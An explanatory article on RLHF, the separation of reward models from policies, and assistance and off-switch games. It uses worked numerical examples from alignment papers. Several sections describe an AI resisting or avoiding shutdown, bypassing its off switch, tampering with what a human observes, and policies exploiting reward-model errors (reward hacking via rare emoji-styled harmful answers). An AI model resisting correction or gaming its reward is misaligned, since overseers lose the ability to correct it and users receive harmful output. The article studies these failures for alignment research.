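# Safety guarantees lost when a reward model is trained apart from the policy

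## What does it mean to train a reward model apart from the policy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on human judgments when nobody can write down a rule for what counts as a good result. Its standard form uses two models. The *reward model* learns from people's judgments to score any answer. The *policy*, the model people eventually use, writes the answers and is trained to produce ones that score well. Developers usually finish training the reward model first and keep its parameters fixed while the policy trains, so human judgments affect the policy's training only through the scores.

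Those numbers are a *proxy reward*, a substitute for the *true reward*, which is what people actually want. A policy trained hard enough on the proxy can keep raising its score while its answers get worse. Some safety properties hold, under stated conditions, for an agent that treats learning the reward and acting on it as a single problem, but can fail when a separate model handles each part.

### The standard pipeline

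The best-known version comes from the company OpenAI, which used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors write example answers, and the developers fine-tune GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts and produced the starting policy.
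2. Contractors rank between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings. The reward model begins as a copy of the starting policy with its last layer removed, and it puts out a single number in place of text. This step used 33,000 prompts.
3. The policy answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy to score higher. No person labels anything at this stage.

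People compare answers in the second step because they are bad at grading them on an absolute scale. To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,A)$ is the score that the reward model gives to answer $A$. The left side is the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

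*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from a public dataset of human preferences. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the person preferred that answer. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer 0.5 (the numbers are invented). The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the reward model assigns the person's actual choice a probability of 82%. Its loss on this comparison is minus the logarithm of that probability, or 0.20. If the person had picked the Zuma answer, the loss would have been 1.70. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the average loss over many thousands of comparisons is small.

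Comparisons can only teach the reward model differences between scores, because adding 10 to the scores of both answers would leave its prediction the same. The scores are also rough. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labelers they weren't trained on about 70% of the time. The policy gets only one number per answer, with no margin of error to show how rough it is.

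The last step then looks for the policy that does best on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big]$$

The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts from the collection $D$ and over the policy's own answers. The starting policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The logarithm compares an answer's probability under $\pi$ with its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Its average is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, in units called nats. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for each nat.

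Suppose that only the two South African answers are possible, that the starting policy writes the Ramaphosa answer 20% of the time, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. The starting policy has an average score of 0.8 and no penalty. A policy that always wrote the Ramaphosa answer would score 2, but it would be 1.61 nats from the starting policy, so its penalty would be 0.80 and its net score 1.20. The best policy under the formula writes the Ramaphosa answer about 83% of the time. Its average score is 1.75 and its penalty is 0.46, which gives a net score of 1.29.

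If the reward model had learned the wrong thing about South Africa and the two scores were swapped, the same arithmetic would produce a policy that answers Jacob Zuma 99% of the time, because the true reward does not appear in the formula. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the true reward and the reward model's score the proxy gap. The KL penalty does nothing to close this gap, but it can limit how far the policy moves. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid.

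### Where the split came from

Training a reward model apart from the policy began as a way to save human time. Reinforcement learning agents can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to rate in full. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and used it to rate everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour. The researchers estimated that the separate reward model cut human effort by a factor of roughly a thousand.

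The two networks in that system were separate, but they trained at the same time. People compared clips of the policy's latest behavior, the researchers used those comparisons to update the reward model, and the updated model then scored the policy. The researchers also tried gathering all the comparisons at the beginning. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley repeated endlessly.

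A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the split into a research program in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They separated learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, partly because a separate reward function lets developers inspect what an agent is aiming at. They too had both parts learn concurrently, and they cited early experiments in which agents learned to exploit a *frozen reward model*, one whose parameters stay fixed while the policy trains.

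With language models, reward models came to be trained largely before reinforcement learning rather than during it. Ziegler and colleagues, who brought the method to text, tried collecting all the labels beforehand and also collecting them as the policy trained. Collecting them beforehand made training much simpler and worked just as well for tasks such as continuing a passage in a cheerful style. But for one of their two summarization tasks, people had a 71% preference for the policy whose reward model had kept learning. Three years later, Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers could repeat the labeling and training steps indefinitely, but most of their own comparison data came from the supervised policies that existed before reinforcement learning began.

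### What plays the reward model's part in 2026

The symbol $r(x,y)$ can stand for anything that takes an answer and returns a score. A model that outputs only a number, like the one above, is a *scalar* reward model, and there are now other kinds.

One alternative is a judge that writes out its verdict. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) is a large reasoning model that reads two answers and analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of each before scoring and ranking them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) favors such judges over Bradley-Terry models because several studies had found that they generalize better and are harder to game. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), however, scalar models performed better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little when scaled to 70 billion, while written-verdict judges improved considerably between 7 and 32 billion.

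Another option is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks one at a time. Under the definition in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), the reward can be a weighted sum of the marks, and the policy typically trains on the same KL-penalized objective as before. A rubric for the South African question might give three points for naming the right person and one for warning that the answer may be out of date.

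For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer against a known solution or a set of tests. Developers have extended this approach to other tasks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single training stage with automatically verifiable rewards for software engineering, search, mathematics, safety and ordinary chat. Many systems mix methods. For example, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses checkers where a task allows them, a judge that writes a verdict where it does not, and a rubric for research reports.

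A checker needs no human comparisons and may involve no learning, but it is still a proxy. Wang and colleagues point out that a program checking only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds that being able to verify an answer does not settle what to reward, or by how much. The developers still have to decide both, and the policy trains on their choices.

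### Three ways of joining the parts

A *unified learner* is a system that combines reward learning and acting. The term covers three different designs, and a system can have one without the others.

The deepest change is to make learning and acting one decision problem. The agent is uncertain about the reward, so it has no fixed score to maximize, and it weighs each action by what it achieves and what it might reveal about what people want. The usual formal model is the *assistance game*, in which a human and a machine share a reward that only the human knows at the start. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a proof that one can solve such a game as a single planning problem in which the reward is hidden. In their solutions, the human acts partly to teach, and the robot interprets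 those actions as teaching. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, propose assistance games as an alternative to RLHF for training AI assistants, but acknowledge that earlier work had solved them only in simple settings.

Christiano and colleagues remarked that their method could count as a special case of this game in which the human may only state preferences. The resemblance is limited, because their policy maximized the current reward estimate as if it were correct and had no part in choosing what to ask people. A separate rule used uncertainty about the reward to choose which clips to show them, by looking for pairs on which several reward models disagreed.

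A second design, *co-training*, updates the reward model and the policy in the same run, as was done in 2017. New labels can correct the scores in places the policy has only recently reached. Between corrections, however, the policy is still trained to maximize the latest score, so its decision problem has the same form as before.

The third design uses *one set of weights* both to act and to supply the reward. In *self-judging*, a model scores its own answers for training. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the policy under training also writes the rubrics for its own later training. Direct Preference Optimization trains the policy directly on human comparisons with no separate reward model, and the policy's own probabilities then define an *implicit reward*. Merging the weights does not necessarily make the agent less certain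 about the reward, because a model can grade its own answer and then optimize for that grade as it would for a grade from any other source. The InstructGPT reward model started as a copy of the policy, but the two were trained separately from then on, so they do not count as merged.

### Five properties at stake

Whether any of these designs makes a system safer depends on which property is meant. Five properties matter most. The second uses the term *regret*, which means the true reward lost compared with the best available policy.

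1. Choosing does not inflate expectations: on average, the action that the agent picks turns out as well as the agent predicted.
2. Small errors in the learned reward cause only small regret.
3. When the agent is unsure what people want, it asks them or defers to them.
4. The agent gains nothing by steering what it learns about the reward, for instance by influencing the people who give the feedback.
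5. The judge knows what the actor knows, so the actor cannot earn a high score by exploiting facts that the judge lacks.

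## What is guaranteed when learning the reward and acting on it are one problem?

When learning the reward and acting on it form a single decision problem, a machine can have an incentive to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off, without anyone programming in either behavior. Researchers have proved this for simplified games between one human and one machine. The proofs depend on assumptions about both players, and most of the later debate is about what happens when those assumptions fail.

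### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game that most later work builds on. A human and a robot (the usual name for the machine, whether or not it has a body) act in the same world. The game has these ingredients:

- a set of states $S$ that the world can be in;
- the actions open to the human, $A^H$, and to the robot, $A^R$;
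- a rule $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of things the human might want, and a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that scores each step on the supposition that she wants $\theta$;
- starting probabilities $P_0$ for the first state and for $\theta$, which both players know;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

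At the start, chance picks $\theta$, and only the human sees it. On every turn both players see the state, act, watch each other's action and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies, $\pi^H$ for the human and $\pi^R$ for the robot, solves

$$\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

The robot's goal is always to maximize the human's reward, and only its beliefs about $\theta$ change. So a robot that watches someone's morning routine should end up making coffee for her rather than wanting coffee for itself.

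When the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In an example from the same paper, they make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the human thought only of her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she cares mainly about staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

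Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards. Robots had lower regret after watching demonstrations chosen to teach than after watching ones that earned the most reward.

### Why the robot needs to remember only its belief

Planning for two players with private information is usually very hard, because each may have to reason about everything the other has seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is $\theta$, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker. They imagined a coordinator who sees only what both players see. On each turn, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "make two staples if you value staples much more, otherwise make one of each". The human applies the rule to $\theta$, which only she knows.

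The coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model of planning when part of the state is hidden. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible rewards, so a game with 100 world states and three possible rewards has 300. The proof also shows that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's *belief*, the probability it assigns to each $\theta$.

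The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose it thinks the human is equally likely to want A or B, and she does something she would do 90% of the time if she wanted A and 30% of the time if she wanted B. The robot's probability that she wants A rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. A robot that updates this way also gains nothing by steering what it learns, because $\theta$ is drawn at random before the robot acts. This result matters most for reward models that keep learning during training.

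A frozen reward model replaces this belief with one score for each outcome. The same paper proves that once the robot can learn nothing more about the reward, its best policy maximizes the average reward under its belief. If the robot thinks that $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, it should act as though $\theta$ were 1/6. A two-stage system with the right average therefore does just as well while it works alone, but does worse when people could still tell it more about the reward.

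The reduction to a POMDP makes the problem easier, but exact solutions are still intractable in general, according to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. The reduction also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their policies before the game starts, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the two players interact repeatedly. Laidlaw and colleagues have trained an assistant on an assistance game.

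### What a merged agent can do that a two-stage agent cannot

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire et al., 2020) compares the two designs in small simulated kitchens. The two-stage agent learns the reward, stops learning, and then acts. The merged agent uses one policy for both learning and acting, so it can weigh asking a question against any other action.

In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for a human who is out, and it does not know which filling she wants. Every pie needs dough, so the merged agent makes the dough and asks about the filling when she returns. If she will be back too late, it bakes the pie that people usually like best. The two-stage agent cannot follow this plan, because the plan requires acting, then learning, then acting again.

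A merged agent can also wait to ask a question until the answer matters. In another kitchen example, the robot knows that the human wants apple pie, but some of the apples may have worms, and it does not know whether she would want those in the compost or the trash. The merged agent asks only if it finds worms. The two-stage agent must decide whether to ask before it picks up any apples. If it asked every time and one batch in five had worms, it would use only one answer in five. Dylan Hadfield-Menell made a similar point in an interview on the podcast AXRP about a robot that designs computer chips. It would learn what people want from chips but not their other preferences, because only useful information helps it earn reward.

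In the last kitchen example, the robot asks no questions. The human wants either a chocolate cake or a cherry pie, and both recipes go faster if she picks up the dough first. If she wants cake, she picks up the chocolate instead to show the robot what she is making. The robot infers that she wants cake and helps her make it. Her action is both a step in the cooking and evidence about the reward, so it does not fit into a learning stage that ends before the cooking begins.

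These kitchens are tiny, and engineers can add some of the same behavior to a two-stage system by hand, as Christiano and colleagues did with their rule for choosing clips. But someone has to design such a rule and decide how much a question is worth. The merged agent decides when to ask using the same objective it uses to choose every other action.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces deference to one choice. A robot is considering an action but does not know the action's value to the human, $U$. It can act at once, bypassing her; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

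Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and -5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 - 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. A human who knows the value will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 on average. The robot therefore gains 2.0 by leaving its off switch alone, even though its goal doesn't include obedience.

Now suppose the policy makes the same choice using a frozen reward model. The model scores the action at 0.4 and shutdown at 0, so the policy acts. The 0.4 score doesn't show that the action has a 40% chance of causing harm. Adding an option to wait for the human's decision would not help, because the policy has no way to treat that decision as evidence about the score. It would treat shutdown as a random event unrelated to the action's value. If shutdown happened half the time, waiting would be worth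 0.2, which is less than the 0.4 from acting.

For a human who allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0, the gain from waiting over the robot's next best option is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0) \,\big\}$$

In the example this is the smaller of 2.4 and 2.0. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even if the robot were 99% sure of the +4, waiting would gain it 0.05. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

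### Humans who make mistakes

Real people sometimes allow bad actions and stop good ones. If the human judges correctly with probability $q$, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 4q - 0.4 \times 5(1-q) = 4.4q - 2$$

This beats the 0.4 from acting when $q$ exceeds about 0.55, so a robot this unsure should defer to anyone who does somewhat better than a coin flip. The more confident the robot is, the better the human has to be:

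| Robot's probability that the action is good | Average value of acting at once | Human accuracy needed for waiting to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 55% |
| 80% | 2.20 | 76% |
| 95% | 3.55 | 94% |
| 99% | 3.91 | 99% |

A robot that is certain of an action's value will defer only to a human who never makes a mistake. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot can also be certain and wrong, and by the same reasoning it won't let a fallible human correct it.

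*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make it better for a robot to act without asking. In its example, a robot assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and it believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from -10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice is infallible. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the robot does better by booking without asking. Her answer may be misleading because of a noisy line, a lie, or her own confusion about what she wants.

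Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Its uncertainty has to be accurate, which is hard to arrange. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants defers more but achieves less for the human, and that the loss grows with the number of available actions.

The theorem also assumes that the human already knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption and studies a human who learns her preferences by trying things. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a visitor who has never had tea or coffee. The robot should not treat her first choice as her settled taste.

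The guarantee also requires that the robot lose no reward by asking. In the running example, even a perfect human's answer is not worth having if asking reduces the reward by more than 2.0. The robot must also value information. Neth points out that some decision rules, including ones that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, can lead an agent to turn down information it could get without losing any reward. An agent's doubt about whether it will update its beliefs correctly can have the same effect. Such doubt would be reasonable, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable.

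### Robots with the wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests what happens when the programmers make a mistake. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and an *incorrigible* system is one that resists correction or shutdown.) In its example, a risky action is worth either 2 or -50, with equal odds, depending on what the human wants, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the robot's reward function turns the -50 into +54.

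A robot with the error prefers the risky action whatever the human wants, so nothing she tells it can change its choice. It is uncertain about what she wants, as the theory recommends, but certain of a false account of what those wants imply. The harmful case comes up in 5% of games and lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no game can score more than 2, the average is negative however the human plays. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the error leaves the robot with no reason to obey it.

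Carey then tried some repairs. If programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can earn 0.9 on average by asking for the safe action and shutting down any robot that does something else. But if the robot can take a route on which the command never reaches it, the faulty robot takes that route. A large reward for shutting down makes every robot shut down, including the sound ones, and the game's value falls to zero. Compensating the robot for exactly the reward it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its reward, but fails if doing so slightly raises it.

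None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. But people want an off switch mostly for when something in the robot is wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. That module would not be part of the merged decision problem.

A robot can also misread people, even when its list of possible goals includes the right one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a human and a robot building a shape from blocks. The human's next block can go on top or at the side if she wants an L, but it has to go at the side if she wants the other shape. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were working alone, so it treats a block at the side as only weak evidence for the other shape. If it initially gives that shape a probability of 25%, her clearest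 possible signal raises this to 40%, and the robot finishes the L. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the L is above two thirds, she cannot stop it from building an L when she wants the other shape.

The robot can remedy this by treating her actions as deliberate signals. A human who wanted the L could have put her block on top, so by putting it at the side she tells the robot that she wants the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, the robot then learns the human's goal in a single step, whatever it believed before. This requires both players to use the same code. Hadfield-Menell warned on AXRP that although people can convey far more through a code than through ordinary behavior, there is no limit to how badly the robot may do if the two sides' codes don't match. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that reading actions this way makes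 the robot more responsive to people, however accurate its model of them is.

### Does deference last?

A robot that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, bases an objection on this. An AI thinks that one of three goals is right and starts to pursue the first. When its programmers reach for the off switch, it concludes that the right goal must be one of the other two. Suppose a compromise between those two would achieve 40% of what is possible under either, while the humans, who know the right goal, would achieve 60% on their own (both percentages are invented). The AI then does best to let them shut it down.

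But the AI might do better by avoiding shutdown, studying the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then achieving nearly 100%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. Making the AI believe that it cannot learn the goal by watching people does not help, because it defers only if it believes that what people do depends on the right goal. An AI that expects to learn nothing more maximizes the average of the goals it still considers possible, like any system with a fixed reward.

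The off-switch game leaves this option out because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged. In the running example, waiting for a human who is right 80% of the time is worth 4.4 × 0.8 - 2 = 1.52. If the robot could instead disable the switch, investigate for itself and be right 95% of the time, it would get 2.18. The robot therefore has a reason to defer only while the human is its best available source of information.

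Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) prints a short exchange in which Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute debate the objection. The institute had long argued that uncertainty would not make an AI correctable. Russell answered that an AI becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave every better goal a probability of zero at the start. He said that if what it learns is off by 0.1%, people still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had. He added that continuing to run and observe is itself an action, so the AI should ask permission for that too unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

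Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would by then have settled on an average of possible goals that is far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that people never need to switch off, but even that AI would not let them edit the rule.

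The two sides disagree more about the AI's starting beliefs than about the logic. If those beliefs include the truth and the evidence leads the AI to it, then by the time the AI stops deferring it knows what people want, and little is lost. If they leave out something that matters, the AI will resist correction when people most need to correct it. Such omissions are common. Hadfield-Menell's example on AXRP is a social network that measures how much people use the site but not how much they regret using it. More data about use will not supply the missing measure. Deference based on uncertainty therefore protects people from gaps in the AI's knowledge that its designers allowed for, but not from mistakes in the designers' account of how behavior reveals what people want. Carey's example with the sign error contains a mistake of this second kind.

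### Robots that know things the human does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each player see only part of the situation. In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has been given is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

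| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is -1, and to approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. The average result is 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The best assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the human is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing.

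The assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always defers and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant defers on only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

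In these examples the human gets a higher payoff when the assistant skips the question, so losing deference does not reduce her reward. Losing deference becomes dangerous if the payoffs leave out something she cares about, and Garber and colleagues note that most formal payoff functions cannot express everything people want. They also cite Emmons and others, who found that an assistant can have a reason to tamper with what the human sees when she sees only part of the situation.

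Better communication solves the problem only when the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed. It can then again always defer without loss. If it can communicate less than that, allowing it one more possible message can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring. Garber and colleagues leave open how often this happens outside examples built to produce it.

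## Why does an accurate reward model not guarantee a good policy?

Training a policy is a search for high-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Stronger optimization finds more of the reward model's mistakes. The damage depends on where those mistakes are. Moderate errors spread evenly over all answers make the scores too optimistic but still let training improve the policy, while large errors on a few rare answers can ruin it.

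### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The true values of the answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error from the same distribution to each. The reward model ranks 75% of randomly chosen pairs correctly, but the answer it scores highest gets about 3.55 on average and is worth only about 1.77. Error accounts for the other half of the score, because picking the highest score favors answers with large positive errors.

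Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who take unbiased estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect to be disappointed. In their example, three options are all worth 0, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The option that looks best appears, on average, to be worth 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, and this pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their figures in 2007.

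They propose a Bayesian remedy. In the example with 100 answers, true values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so a Bayesian learner estimates each answer's value as half its score. Its estimate for the winner is 1.77, which is right on average. This requires the right prior. If the true values had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the learner still halved the scores, it would estimate 1.40 for a winner worth 0.56 on average.

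Halving every score makes the predictions more accurate but leaves the same answer on top. The correction can change which answer is best when the reward model's error is larger for some answers than for others. An answer that scores 3 with the usual error is worth 1.5 on average, while one that scores 2 with half the usual error is worth 1.6. A policy that chooses by score alone picks the first answer, which is worse on average, unless the developers have already corrected the scores.

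Selection alone does not make the policy worse. With 10,000 answers to choose from, the top-scoring answer would have a score of about 5.45 and a true value of about 2.72. As the number of answers grows, the top answer's score overstates its true value by more, but the true value keeps rising.

For the true value to fall, the higher-scoring answers must be worse, at least among those the policy now writes. For a policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective, the condition is exact:

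$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r^*, r)$$

Lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, reduces the true reward $r^*$ exactly when the learned reward $r$ and $r^*$ are negatively correlated among the current policy's answers. A few badly overrated answers are enough to make the correlation negative. Independent Gaussian errors never do this, but errors with heavier tails can eliminate the gain from weakening the penalty.

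### A tiny error and the worst possible policy

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), in their summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, describe a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can come in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. That style will be very rare in the reward model's training data, so a wrong score for it adds almost nothing to the average error.

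Some invented numbers show what happens next. A refusal has a true reward of 1 and any harmful answer has 0. The chatbot starts out refusing 60% of the time, giving a plain harmful answer 39.9% of the time and an emoji answer 0.1% of the time, and the reward model's training data has the same mix. The reward model scores refusals and plain harmful answers correctly but gives the emoji answer a 2. Its average error is only 0.002. The best policies under the KL-penalized objective are then:

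| KL penalty $\beta$ | Refusals | Plain harmful answers | Emoji answers | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 8% | 1% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.4% | 20% | 1.19 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 3% | less than 0.01% | 97% | 1.97 | 0.03 |

The score rises all the way down the table. The true reward peaks at about 0.94, when $\beta$ is about 0.33 and the emoji answer has become as common as the plain harmful one. Weakening the penalty further mostly replaces refusals with emoji answers.

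Fluri and colleagues use the term *error-regret mismatch* for cases where a reward model has a small error but the policy that is best under it has a large regret. They measure error as the average gap between the learned and true rewards on the training data, divided by the true reward's range. They scale regret so that the best policy has 0 and the worst has 1. A data distribution is *safe*, for an error limit $\varepsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, if every reward model within the error limit leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

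Their positive result is that if the data gives every possible answer some probability, a small enough error does guarantee low regret. For a single prompt and no KL penalty, it is enough that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{p_{\min}\,L}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the rarest answer's share of the data. Fluri and colleagues prove that no bound of this kind could be more than $\sqrt{2}$ times looser. In the chatbot example, keeping regret below 0.1 would require an error below 0.00007, about 28 times smaller than the reward model's 0.002. Real language models are far worse off. An answer of 100 words, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and no developer can train a reward model to an error that small.

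The negative result holds for any fixed error limit $\varepsilon$. If some policy has regret of at least $L$, and its answers make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data, then the data is unsafe. The proof builds a reward model like the one in the chatbot example. This model is correct everywhere except on the bad policy's answers, which it rates above everything else.

Collecting a better mix of data may not help. Suppose the error limit is $\varepsilon$ and there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies that have no answers in common. Their shares of the data cannot add up to more than 1, so under any data distribution at least one policy has a share of $\varepsilon$ or less, which makes that distribution unsafe. With an error limit of 1%, a hundred styles of harmful answer would be enough.

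The KL penalty changes these results but doesn't remove the problem. If the error is small enough, the trained policy is certain to have less regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already the best one under the penalized objective. But for any fixed error limit, mismatches remain possible if the bad answers are rare enough, and how rare depends partly on the strength of the penalty. In the chatbot example, when $\beta$ is 0.5, a score of 2 for the emoji answer does little harm, but a score of 5 would make the chatbot write emoji answers 82% of the time, and the reward model's average error would still be 0.005.

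Fluri and colleagues also prove a version for standard RLHF, in which people compare answers from the starting policy. The data is unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad enough answer that the starting policy is unlikely enough to write. They expect language models to meet this condition, because these models give almost every possible answer a tiny probability.

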